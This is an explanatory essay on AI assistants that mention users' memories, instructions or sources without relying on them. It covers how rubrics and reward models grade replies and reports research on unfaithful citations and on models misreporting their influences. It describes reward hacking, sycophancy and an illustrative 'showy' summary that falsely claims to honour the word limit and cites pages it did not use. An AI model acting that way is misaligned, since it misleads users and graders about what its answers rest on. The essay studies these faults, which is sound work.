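# When AI assistants mention their context without using it

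## What an assistant is given and how its answers are graded

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model (a program that produces text piece by piece) that its developers have trained to answer requests in conversation. The model's input, called its context, includes the latest question, rules from the company that runs the product, the earlier conversation, files the user has attached, web pages from a search and, increasingly, facts about the user from older chats.

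Replies often refer to that context with phrases such as "as you asked" or "since you are a nurse", or with a page number after a sentence. Readers tend to take these references as a sign that the instruction, job or page affected the answer. Often it did, but in other cases the rest of the reply would have been the same without it. This happens in citations, claims to have followed instructions and remarks about the user's life. What the model receives as text, and what the people and programs grading its replies can check, help explain how this can happen.

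### The kinds of context

*Effective context engineering for AI agents*, an Anthropic guide for developers, defines context as the set of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model receives when it generates text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, treats that input as a list of messages, each with a role that identifies its source: system for OpenAI, developer for whoever built the application, user, assistant for the model's own earlier replies, and tool for the output of a program such as a search engine. When instructions conflict, system messages outrank developer messages, which outrank the user's. Tool output and quoted text have no authority by default, so the model should treat an order hidden in a web page only as information. OpenAI replaced this edition on 29 October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two texts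 in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking essentially unchanged.

A hypothetical user's stored profile reads "vegetarian, training for a marathon". She attaches a 30-page report on iron in endurance sport and asks for a summary of under 120 words, with sources.

| Kind of context | Who or what supplies it | In the runner's case |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The model's maker and the application's developer | Rules on tone, safety and the handling of personal facts |
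| Request and constraints | The user | A summary, under 120 words, with sources |
| Sources | The user, or a search tool | The report on iron |
| Tool results | Programs that the model calls | Text that a file reader extracted from the report |
| Conversation history | The user and the assistant | Nothing yet, as she has just opened a new chat |
| Stored facts about the user | A memory system | "Vegetarian, training for a marathon" |

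Sources and stored facts reach the model in the same stream of text as everything else. To search, the model writes a message to the search tool, a program runs the query, the application adds the result to the conversation as a new message, and the model runs again on the longer conversation. The result may include only part of a document. Anthropic says its programming agent, Claude Code, keeps file paths and links and loads data when a task needs it, sometimes just the first or last lines of a large file. A reply can therefore cite a document even if the model received only a few paragraphs of it.

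ChatGPT's memory feature works similarly. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, ChatGPT may add relevant information from past chats to new ones, as it does with custom instructions, the notes users write to apply to all their conversations. Under the newer system in OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process reviews past chats and keeps a set of notes up to date. The runner's profile is ordinary by these standards. In an OpenAI help text reproduced in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a user asks ChatGPT to remember a vegetarian diet when it recommends recipes. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), OpenAI's personalization lead gave marathon training as her example.

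Developers can also tell the model what to do with such facts, and their instructions differ considerably. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) contains two prompts for assistants with a store of memories. Under the milder one, the model should work in a memory where it is clearly relevant and never force it. Under the stronger one, it should always look for connections and leave a memory out only if it is completely unrelated and would mislead. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots over time, instructed its chatbot to show personalization through content, tone and suggestions instead of stating what it knew about the user. OpenAI has since moved towards restraint. Under its October 2026 Model Spec, a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

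A fact in the context may have no effect on the answer. Anthropic reports that all models, to differing degrees, recall information less accurately as the number of tokens in the context grows, a decline engineers call context rot. In very long ChatGPT conversations, the application cuts the history down, so some of the text never reaches the model. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know which parts are left.

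### Two replies to the runner

Suppose the attached report covers meat and fish as well as plant foods, and weightlifters as well as runners. On page 19 it has a result that few readers would guess: in a trial of 212 runners, an iron tablet every second day worked as well as one every day. Here is a reply that uses everything the runner supplied and says nothing about her:

> Runners in heavy training lost iron faster than they replaced it, and low stores were most common among those who ate no meat (p. 4). Lentils, tofu and fortified cereal made up the shortfall when eaten with fruit or peppers, whose vitamin C helps absorption, but tea or coffee at the same meal undid much of that benefit (p. 11). In the trial of 212 runners, an iron tablet every second day restored stores as well as a daily one, with fewer stomach complaints (p. 19). The paper recommends a blood test before the longest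 weeks of training and advises against taking iron tablets without one (p. 23).

That comes to about 100 words. The diet and the marathon show only in the selection, since the meat dishes and the weightlifters have gone. The page numbers do refer to the context, but she asked for them. The next reply does the reverse:

> Since you're a vegetarian training for a marathon, I've kept your goals in mind while going through your report. Here is your summary in under 120 words, with sources:
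>
> Iron is an essential mineral that helps the blood carry oxygen to the muscles (p. 4). Athletes who do not get enough of it may feel tired and perform below their best (p. 4). Low iron can also cause pale skin, headaches and shortness of breath, which many people put down to hard exercise (p. 11). Good dietary sources include lean red meat, poultry, fish, beans and leafy green vegetables (p. 11). A balanced diet, enough sleep and plenty of water also support recovery and overall health (p. 19). Some people may benefit from a daily iron supplement, but too much iron can cause side effects, so it is important to talk to a doctor first (p. 23). By paying attention to iron, athletes of every level can train well, recover faster and stay healthy all year round.
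>
> As you asked, I've kept this short and based it on the report. Good luck with the marathon!

This showy reply mentions the diet, the race, the word limit and the report, but its summary recommends red meat to a vegetarian and runs to 126 words, not counting the page references. The summary also omits the trial, and every sentence in it is general knowledge that a model could produce from the topic alone.

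Real replies seldom do only one or the other, and a single reply can both mention context and use it. OpenAI illustrates its memory system with a plan for a trip to Singapore. The sample reply opens by listing the traveller's "known constraints", including a liking for wildlife photography and a need for strong air conditioning, then builds the days around them, with a night safari and indoor breaks at midday.

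### What the graders have in front of them

Once a model has learned to continue ordinary text, the next stage of training is usually supervised fine-tuning. People or a stronger model write good replies to sample requests, and training makes each token of those replies more probable. For a context *x* and a sample reply with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, it minimizes the sum of −log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁…*y*ₜ₋₁), where π is the probability the model assigns to the next token. Nobody grades the model's own replies at this stage. The model is trained only to match the wording of the samples, and the sum treats the tokens of "as you asked" the same way as the tokens of the trial result. It has no term for whether the sample's writer had opened the report.

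Preference training, widely known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses a second model, the reward model, to grade replies. Raters compare two replies to the same request, and developers train the reward model to score the preferred reply higher. The probability that raters prefer reply A to reply B is usually modeled as σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where *r* is the score and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The assistant then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) say the goal is to maximize the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the assistant has drifted from its starting point.

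What a rater sees depends on the set-up. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023; *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*) built Chatbot Arena to collect such comparisons. Visitors put one question to two anonymous models and voted for the reply they preferred, about 30,000 times in the first month. These voters saw their own question and the two replies. A paid rater with the runner's request might also have the report, though checking six page references takes far longer than reading two short texts. After the human ratings are collected, the reward model scores replies by itself, from text. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such models tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting.

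Since human ratings are slow and costly, Zheng and colleagues also tried language models as judges. They gave the judge a question and either two answers to compare or one to score, sometimes with a reference solution. GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This 2023 result helped make language models a standard substitute for human raters.

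Rubric-based reinforcement learning gives the judge a checklist. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each request, working from a reference answer, and label each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version the judge marks each criterion *c*ⱼ as met (1) or unmet (0), and the reward is the weighted share that the reply meets:

*r* = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ

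Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0 and important ones 0.7. Suppose the runner's rubric has two essential criteria, "under 120 words" and "reports the trial result", and two important ones, "cites pages" and "takes the user's diet and training into account". The silent reply meets all four and scores 3.4/3.4, or 1. A lenient judge might give the showy reply credit for both important criteria because of its page numbers and opening line, for a score of 1.4/3.4, or about 0.41. If the rubric left out the trial criterion and the judge believed the showy reply's claim about its length without checking, that reply would score 2.4/2.4 and tie with the silent one.

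The results of training depend a great deal on how specific the criteria are. In medical tests by Gunjal and colleagues, training against rubrics written with a reference answer scored 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for rubrics written without one, 23.9% for a judge's plain score from 1 to 10, and 20.4% for supervised fine-tuning on expert answers. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each request because it missed what the particular request called for.

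The judge's inputs matter as much. In that work, the judge received the request, the reply and the criteria. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which used questions about images, the judge received the reply and one criterion but not the image, so the criterion had to include any fact the judge needed from the image. Gunjal and colleagues make it a design goal that a grader can assess each criterion in isolation, without outside context. This makes marking consistent. But judging whether a reply depended on the report means comparing it with what the reply would have been without the report, and a judge given a single reply can't make that comparison.

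*Autorubric* (2026) tested this kind of training in a small experiment with 402 requests from *AdvancedIF* (2025), a benchmark of complex instructions with criteria written by experts. Most of the requests were used to train a small open model, and 81 were held out for testing. On those 81, the number of replies that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. Replies improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, but still failed some about content and facts. The model was trained only once. A second test, with fresh replies graded by a different judge, pointed the same way, but *Autorubric* calls this result inconclusive because both the replies and the judge had changed.

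Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR, replaces the judge with a program. Gunjal and colleagues treat it as a rubric with a single criterion. The reward is 1 if the reply matches a known answer or passes a test, as in mathematics and programming, and 0 otherwise. For the runner's request, a program could count the words and check that page numbers appear. The showy reply would fail the word count even though it mentions the limit, but a hundred words of general knowledge with page numbers attached would pass both checks.

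None of the judges described here received a log of the pages the model had opened. This is a design choice, and it is changing for agents that do multi-step tasks. Shan and Shao describe methods that score the stages of such a task separately, which requires a record of them. The user's later experience is harder to include because replies are normally graded soon after they are written, well before the runner has a blood test or learns that half as many tablets would have been enough.

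### Proxies and reward hacking

In machine learning, reward hacking is when the measured reward rises without any improvement in what the reward was meant to measure. Suppose a parent wants a tidy bedroom and pays a child for a clear floor, a proxy that is quick to check and usually accompanies a tidy room. The child can push everything under the bed and collect more money, though the room is no tidier. A model can do something similar without planning to, because training makes high-scoring replies more probable, regardless of why they scored well.

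The same can happen with words that refer to context. A reply that draws on the runner's diet may well mention it, and a judge can find "since you're a vegetarian" faster than it can work out whether the advice suits a vegetarian. Shan and Shao describe a form of reward hacking in which a model learns to repeat the rubric's keywords, for instance by stating that it has ensured safety, without doing the work they refer to. They consider it well established that optimizing too hard against an imperfect reward does damage, but present their catalogue of verbal tricks as a synthesis from the literature.

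Some developers already account for the difference between mentioning context and using it when they write grading instructions. A judge's prompt in *MetaRubric* (2026) requires "substantive correctness, not tone, headings, or topical overlap". OpenAI describes a memory test in which a vegetarian user asks for meal ideas and the grade depends on whether the suggestions are vegetarian.

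## The difference between mentioning context and using it

An assistant that recommends lentil soup to everybody would pass OpenAI's memory test without using its memory. To tell whether a stored fact changed the recommendation, a grader needs to know what the assistant would have recommended without it.

### Claiming and showing understanding

Researchers who study human conversation drew a related distinction decades before ChatGPT. *Understanding as an embodied, situated and sequential achievement in interaction* (Mondada, 2011) reproduces an example that Harvey Sacks, the sociologist who founded conversation analysis, invented for his lectures. One speaker asks where the other is staying, and the other answers "Pacific Palisades", a neighborhood of Los Angeles. The first speaker might then reply "oh at the west side of town" or just "oh Pacific Palisades". Saying where the place is demonstrates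 understanding, because it requires some knowledge of what the name refers to. Repeating the name only claims understanding, since anyone who heard it could do that. Even a wrong reply such as "oh in the center of town" is informative, because the other speaker can hear the mistake and correct it.

When an assistant tells a runner "Since you're a vegetarian," it is mostly repeating a word from her profile. To advise her to eat lentils with peppers and avoid tea around the meal, it has to work out what being a vegetarian means for her diet.

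People often accept a claim of understanding without asking for evidence. Ingram and Andrews, in *Claims and demonstrations of understanding in whole class interactions*, studied videos of 39 mathematics lessons in English secondary schools. When a teacher asked "does that make sense?" and the class said yes, the lesson went on without anyone learning what the students had understood. In just over 40% of such checks, the teacher moved on without waiting for an answer. When a student explained something, the teacher responded to the content of the explanation, often with a further question. Claims of understanding therefore serve to keep the lesson moving, and an assistant's friendly opening line may serve the same purpose.

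Sacks's distinction isn't quite enough for grading AI replies, because it concerns what speakers make visible to each other. Ingram and Andrews explicitly avoid any claim about whether the students really understood. A lentil recipe looks like a demonstration even if the assistant gives it to everyone. The inquiry can't go much further with people, since nobody can replay a conversation with one remark missing, but a researcher can delete one line of a language model's context and run the model again to see whether the reply changes.

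### Use as dependence

The idea behind that experiment has a long history in philosophy. David Lewis published the best-known version in 1973, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes it. In his account, when two events both happened, the second causally depends on the first if it would not have happened without the first.

That is too strict for a language model, which chooses its words partly at random and may suggest curry on one run and pasta on the next. Lewis later allowed for chance by saying that an event depends on an earlier one if it would have been much less likely had the earlier one not happened. In the encyclopedia's example, a bomb is wired to a Geiger counter, and a dial sets how likely it is to explode. Someone turns the dial up and the bomb goes off. It might have gone off at the low setting too, but turning the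 dial was still a cause.

The same reasoning gives a definition of use. Let *x* be the full context, *k* one piece of it, and *x*′ the same context without *k* or with a different version of *k*. Collect many replies to each, delete every phrase that refers to *k*, and sort what is left into kinds *z* that matter for the request. Then

*D*(*k*) = ½ Σ | P(*z* | *x*) − P(*z* | *x*′) |

where the sum runs over all the kinds and P(*z* | *x*) is the probability that a stripped reply is of kind *z*. *D* is 0 if the piece makes no difference, and 1 if the two sets of replies have no kind in common. The assistant uses *k* to the extent that *D*(*k*) exceeds what chance variation between runs would produce.

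Suppose the runner asks for a dinner idea. A researcher collects 100 replies with the runner's full profile, then removes one fact at a time and collects 100 more replies for each missing fact. The numbers are invented.

| Dinner suggested | Full profile | Without "vegetarian" | Without "training for a marathon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat or fish | 2 | 55 | 2 |
| Vegetarian, high in carbohydrate | 30 | 10 | 28 |
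| Other vegetarian | 68 | 35 | 70 |

This assistant uses the diet, for which *D* = ½(0.53 + 0.20 + 0.33) = 0.53. It ignores the marathon, for which *D* = ½(0 + 0.02 + 0.02) = 0.02, less than two batches of 100 replies to an identical prompt would usually differ.

Suppose the assistant never mentions the diet but opens 90 of the 100 full-profile replies with "since you're training for a marathon". Without that fact in the profile, the phrase never appears. If the researcher left the phrase in and treated replies with and without it as different kinds, *D* for the marathon would rise from 0.02 to 0.90, well above the figure for the diet. The researcher therefore has to remove mentions before comparing replies. A mention disappears when the fact it refers to is removed, so it would always count as a change, and mentioning a fact would be enough to make it appear relevant.

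A researcher testing whether a response used a piece of context should delete only the references to that piece. The runner asked for sources, and the page numbers in her summary refer to the report. To test whether the summary used the report, the researcher should delete the page numbers and compare the remaining sentences. The page numbers have to stay if the test is whether the assistant followed her request, because they are the sources she asked for.

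Almost any added text changes a model's output somewhat, so the definition would be useless without some judgment in sorting replies into kinds. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which false statements in the context cut one model's accuracy on a set of questions from 79.4% to 22.4%. True statements also lowered accuracy, and so did adding the model's own earlier answer. If any difference in output counted as use, a model would use nearly everything in its context. The difference has to matter for the request, as it does when a dinner suggested for a vegetarian contains meat.

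*D* also describes how an assistant behaves over many runs and gives only odds for a single reply. In the table, 45 of 100 dinners were meatless even without the stored diet, so nobody can tell whether the assistant would have suggested a particular chickpea curry anyway.

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) apply a simpler version to questions with short answers. When information such as a user's guess points to a particular answer and the model gives that answer, they rerun the question four times without the information. They call the information influential if the answer comes up at most once in the reruns and non-influential if it comes up three or four times. They drop cases where it comes up twice. Their rule is narrower than *D* in one respect. If a wrong guess prompts the model to add a correction, the reply has changed, but they count the guess as non-influential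 because the model did not adopt it.

### Four combinations

An assistant can mention context without using it, or use it without mentioning it. In all but the last of these examples, the runner has again asked for a dinner idea.

| | The content depends on the fact | The content does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| The reply mentions the fact | "Since you don't eat meat, try chickpea curry." Without the fact, the assistant suggests chicken. | "Since you're training for a marathon, try chickpea curry." Without the fact, it suggests the same curry. |
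| The reply does not mention the fact | "Try chickpea curry." Without the stored diet, it suggests chicken. | She asks how many kilometers are in five miles, and the reply gives the number. |

From the outside, the two replies that mention a fact look equally attentive. Only the reruns tell them apart.

Users often want an assistant to use context without mentioning it, as in the silent summary of the iron report, but this can also mislead them. Suppose a user asks how often to take an iron tablet and adds that she thinks it's every second day, and the assistant agrees. She has a second opinion only if the assistant would have given that answer without her guess. Otherwise it has just repeated her guess, and its reply may be word for word the same in both cases.

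Zhou and colleagues tested whether eleven leading models report what they relied on. They added a user's suggested answer to each of 1,708 questions and asked the model to end with a line naming what it had relied on. When the suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the models acknowledged it in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 acknowledged it in 71% and 55%, but they also credited the suggestion in 65% and 23% of the cases where it had made no difference.

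The researchers score both errors together by averaging how often a model credits influential suggestions with how often it refrains from crediting the others. A model that always gives credit, never does, or guesses at random scores 0.50. GPT-5 mini, which gave credit most often, scores about (0.71 + 0.35)/2 = 0.53, so users could learn almost nothing from its credits about what had shaped its answers. GPT-5.5 has the highest score, 0.66. These rates may not apply to remarks that models volunteer, because the models here were asked directly to name their influences.

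A model's reply can also differ from the reasoning it writes beforehand. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model to acknowledge a suggestion's influence in its reasoning. The model scored 0.74 in its reasoning but 0.50 in its final answer. An acknowledgment that appears only in the reasoning doesn't count as a mention here, because the user never sees it.

Asking the model which parts of the context mattered won't settle the question either. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) describes a method for finding words whose removal changes what a model writes, even though the model judges that removing them would change nothing. The paper calls this phantom context influence.

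### Cases that strain the definition

The most common difficulty is that a model may already know what is in the source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for Germany's capital, answers "Berlin" and cites a document containing that answer. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have known it from training and then looked for a passage that agreed. Both this paper and *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) call the second process post-rationalization. The reply is the same in either case. Wallat and colleagues consider a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it, which is the definition of use applied to citations.

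The removal test can miss cases where a model uses a document. If the model still answers "Berlin" after the document is deleted, the test counts the document as unused, and the document did in fact add nothing to the answer. But if a researcher changes the document to say "Bonn" and the model then answers "Bonn", the model was evidently following the text. Removal missed this because the model could also answer from memory. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) deals with the problem by choosing cases where the supplied text contradicts what the model learned in training, so that an answer matching the text must have come from it.

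Either kind of evidence fits the definition, which depends on what would happen if the piece were missing or different. A model that answers "Berlin" whether it gets the true document, the altered one or no document has mentioned the document without using it. Partial knowledge is easier to handle. If a model gets an obscure fact right in 60% of runs without the source and 99% with it, *D* is 0.39, and the source accounts for a good part of the model's accuracy. Zhou and colleagues' method would often classify such a source as non-influential, though they warn that a source may reinforce an answer internally even when the answer stays the same.

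Constraints raise a similar problem when the assistant's usual reply already satisfies them. Suppose its summaries run to about 90 words whatever the user says. The runner's limit of 120 then changes nothing, and "as you asked, I've kept this short" wrongly implies that the assistant shortened the summary for her. She still gets the short summary she wanted, so little harm is done. A limit of 40 words would better test whether the assistant responds to word limits. If the summaries shrink to fit, it does, even though the 120-word limit required no change. If they stay at 90, she should expect them to be too long the next time she needs something brief.

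Removing one piece at a time fails when two pieces supply the same information. Suppose the runner attaches a news article that also reports the tablet trial. The result appears in 90 of 100 summaries when both texts are in the context, in 90 when either one is removed, and in none when both are removed. *D* is 0 for the report and 0 for the article but 0.90 for the pair, so the assistant must have used at least one of them.

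Philosophers call this overdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with several assassins who shoot a victim at the same moment. The death doesn't depend on any one shot, because the others would have been enough. Lewis thought people have no clear judgments about such cases, so he didn't use them to test his theory of causation. For documents, a workable fix is to remove groups of pieces as well as single pieces. A piece then counts as used if it belongs to a group whose removal changes the content, provided that removing any smaller part of that group does not.

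The repair counts a few too many things as causes. In a case that Lewis did think a theory should get right, two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second holds fire when he sees the first pull her trigger. He would have fired if she had not, so the death depends on neither assassin alone, just as in the simultaneous shooting, but only she killed the dictator. Removing both assassins prevents the death, so the group test would wrongly count the second as a cause even though he never fired.

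Lewis's answer was to look at the steps in between. Once the bullet is in the air, the second assassin has already stood down, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the first assassin. The same approach works for an assistant that opens files one at a time. If it finds the trial in the report and never opens the article, we can tell from a log of its steps that it used the report. When both texts are in the context from the start, there may be no such log, and the group test is about the best we can do with reruns alone. This hardly matters to the runner, since she can check the result in either text.

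Like another assassin in the Berlin case, the model's own memory can produce the same result without the document. No one can delete that memory for a test, so researchers alter the document instead and check whether the answer changes.

An assistant should sometimes ignore what it knows about the user. If the runner asks how to reset her router, a good reply neither mentions nor uses her diet or her marathon, and removing either from the context wouldn't change it. The definition measures how much a reply depends on a fact, but not how much it should. It also can't distinguish an assistant that considered the marathon and set it aside from one that the fact didn't affect, but the user gets the same instructions from both. Leaving something out *because of* a fact does count as using it. The silent summary used her diet when it dropped the meat dishes, since a rerun without the diet would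 have included them.

A mention can be useful even if the answer doesn't depend on it. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should cite itself or omit the citation. This would keep the record of the model's process accurate, but the reader would lose a page where she can check the claim. A remark such as "your profile says you're vegetarian" can show a user who started eating fish last year that the stored note is out of date. Sacks's wrong guess about the center of town similarly gave the other speaker something to correct.

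An assistant that says "I've assumed you don't eat fish, so tell me if that's wrong" implies that a correction would change the dinner it suggests. If it would suggest the same curry anyway, the invitation is empty, although the user may still want to fix her profile. The value of checking and correcting context is separate from the value of using it, and *D* excludes it by design because mentions are removed before the comparison.

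### Invented sources, flattery, forgetting and lying

Mentioning context without using it is easy to confuse with other faults, such as citing a made-up article with a plausible title. Wallat and colleagues consider invented sources relatively easy to spot, and note that they were common in early versions of ChatGPT, which had no search component. When an assistant mentions a source without using it, the source is real, was in the context, and may fully support the sentence, so looking it up will not expose the problem.

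Flattery, such as "What a thoughtful question", need not refer to anything in the context beyond the question. Sycophancy includes flattery, but also bending an answer towards what the user seems to believe. This uses the context, because the answer would have been different without the user's opinion, but often the assistant doesn't mention that opinion. An assistant can therefore mention a user's stored facts without using them, and also follow the user's opinions without saying so. Zhou and colleagues took many of their questions from an existing test of sycophancy.

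If the application has cut the start of a long conversation, the model can't use or mention those messages, except by a lucky guess. So a mention is fairly good evidence that the text reached the model. The showy reply to the runner named her diet in its first line but recommended red meat a few sentences later, so the fact was available and affected the greeting but not the advice.

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be untrue and wants the listener to believe. Some mentions of unused context aren't false. "I see you're training for a marathon" makes no claim about the dinner suggestion that follows. "Since you're training for a marathon" does imply a connection, and rerunning the prompt can show that there was none. But a model can produce the phrase because similar phrases were common in its training examples, and models can misjudge which parts of the context affected them.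 To call the false claim a lie, a researcher would need separate evidence that the model had some internal record of the truth and wrote the opposite in order to mislead.

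## Citations to sources the answer did not depend on

Six of the seven sentences in the showy summary ended with a page number, but a model could have written all seven without opening the report. The runner can look up a page to check whether it agrees with the sentence, but that won't show her whether the sentence came from it. Wallat and colleagues call agreement with the source "citation correctness" and reliance on it "citation faithfulness", and later researchers have built several tests on the distinction.

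### Correct but unfaithful

By Wallat and colleagues' definition, every faithful citation is also correct, but a correct citation may be unfaithful. In their example, a model that answers "Berlin" from memory and then finds a matching document gives a correct but unfaithful citation. Another document in the example says that Berlin has the best night-life. If the model cites that one because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation is neither correct nor faithful, and anyone who opens the document can see that.

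A correct but unfaithful citation hardly matters for a fact like the capital of Germany, but it becomes a problem when the model's memory is out of date or the sources disagree. Sources chosen because they agree with an answer will seldom show that it is wrong. Suppose a model writes from memory that people take iron tablets daily, then searches for a page to match. Page 19 mentions daily tablets because one group in the trial took them. The citation is correct, but the runner never learns that half as many tablets work as well.

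Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions for a faithful citation. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or base it on another source, such as a different document or its own memory. If someone adds irrelevant material to the context and the answer stays the same, the citation should too. Their experiment tested only the second condition.

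### The planting probe

They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. For each question, the model received five Wikipedia passages and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document and ran the model again. They assumed that the phrase alone did not justify citing that document, so they counted a citation that moved there as post-rationalization.

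When the phrase was added to a random document, the model cited that document for the phrase in 116 of 936 cases (12%). The rate was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and four sets of questions. Their version, which they call a planting probe, works like this:

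1. The model answers a question from five numbered passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. The researchers pick a sentence and copy four consecutive words from it, choosing the four with the most characters. They paste these words at the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite.
3. They run the model again with the same instructions. It always chooses the most probable next token, so chance plays no part.
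4. They find the sentence in the new answer that best matches the old one and see whether it now cites the altered passage.

One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, an article about Ledger that mentions the role. Passage 4 was a plot summary of a Batman cartoon in which Batman tells Robin to look out for the Joker. Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4 and ran the model again. It gave the same answer but cited passage 4, even though the article about Ledger was still there.

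Any edit to the context can change a model's output, so the researchers also need to know how often the model would cite the chosen passage without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan subtract that rate:

effect of planting = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

These are their results for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia:

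| Where the words went | Cited with planted words | Cited without them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retrieved passage that the answer had not cited | 52 of 371 (14.0%) | 0 of 371 | +14.0 points |
| A passage swapped in from another question | 40 of 371 (10.8%) | 0 of 371 | +10.8 points |
| A passage already cited for another sentence, counting citations anywhere in the answer | 58 of 69 (84.1%) | 69 of 69 (100%) | −15.9 points |
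| The same passages, counting only citations for the chosen sentence | 9 of 69 (13.0%) | 0 of 69 | +13.0 points |

The zero in the top row follows from the design. The researchers picked the passage because the model's original answer did not cite it. Deleting the four planted words restores the original prompt, so the model writes that answer again. Planting therefore accounts for all 14.0 points.

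The 84.1% is an artefact of how the researchers chose passages and counted citations. For this variant, they picked passages that the answer already cited for another sentence, then counted a citation anywhere in the new answer. With nothing planted, all 69 answers cite the passage, so planting lowered the rate. Counting only citations for the chosen sentence gives a rate of 13.0%, close to the rates for the other variants.

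Wallat and colleagues' 55% comes from the same kind of passage and has no control, but they counted only citations for the original phrase, which avoids the crudest form of this error. They also counted only reruns in which the phrase reappeared. Khan and Bhuyan dropped that filter after finding that the four words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody had planted them. The two experiments differ in model, phrase length and scoring, and nobody has worked out which of these explains the gap between 57% and 14%.

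### Does training for correct answers help?

Search agents increasingly learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards them for correct final answers. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other groups had trained from the same Qwen model. They turned off the agents' search and gave the three agents and the Qwen model the same five passages. The table shows how often the citation moved to a passage that had been retrieved but not cited.

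| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (questions with many answers) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia questions) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (questions about web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ significantly from the base model on any of the four. R-Search did worse than the base model on all four, but only the 3.0-point difference on RAGTruth was significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers counted citations anywhere in the answer. Khan and Bhuyan find the overall result unsurprising because none of the rewards depends on which passage the agent cites. An agent that answers correctly gets the same reward whether it cites the cartoon or the article.

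The researchers could easily have missed a useful improvement, such as training that cut moved citations by a third. With these sample sizes, they had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points, which is half the base model's rate on Natural Questions. For Search-R1 on those questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2.

The format was also unfamiliar to the agents, which had been trained to search several times before answering. Search-R1's answer was "I don't know" for 42% of the Natural Questions, compared with 30% for the base model. Training might affect citations differently when an agent chooses its own sources. The comparison also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other kinds of training on search data, because it included no agent trained on the same data without reinforcement learning.

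### What a moved citation shows

Khan and Bhuyan show that four stray words planted in a source can attract the citation for 14% of claims on Wikipedia-based questions. They conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful, which is a broader claim than their experiment supports. The model named Heath Ledger before they added the words to the cartoon summary, so its answer didn't depend on those words, and the new citation is unfaithful. But the original citation of the Ledger article may have been faithful, so the 14% doesn't measure how often ordinary citations point to an unused source.

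The moved citation also doesn't show that the answer came from memory. The model may have read in passage 1 that Ledger played the Joker, written that down, and then picked a passage to cite by matching words. The result would be the same if it had already known the answer. A citation that doesn't move is just as ambiguous, because a model can remember an answer and still recognize which passage supports it best.

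Khan and Bhuyan point out that the model may also have cited the altered passage because it was following instructions. They had told it to answer only from the passages, and after planting, the altered passage did contain the words of the answer. This is hard to believe of the cartoon summary, where the planted fragment ends before Ledger's role is given, but other fragments may have contained the needed fact. The researchers haven't checked a sample by hand. They also always planted the words at the end of the passage, where a model might give them more weight.

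Some evidence from inside a model suggests that answering and citing can be separate processes. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They asked it each question, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that gives the answer and once with an unrelated one. Then they copied internal values from one run into the other to see which values made the model start a citation instead of ending the sentence.

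Whether the model cited a document depended largely on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document. An early layer of the network seems to mark a shared name, such as "Uganda", as a match, and later layers build on that mark. The internal values at the point where the model writes its answer mattered less than the researchers had expected. When they amplified by 20% the parts of the network that promote citing, the model supplied over 90% of the citations it had left out, and its answers stayed about as accurate.

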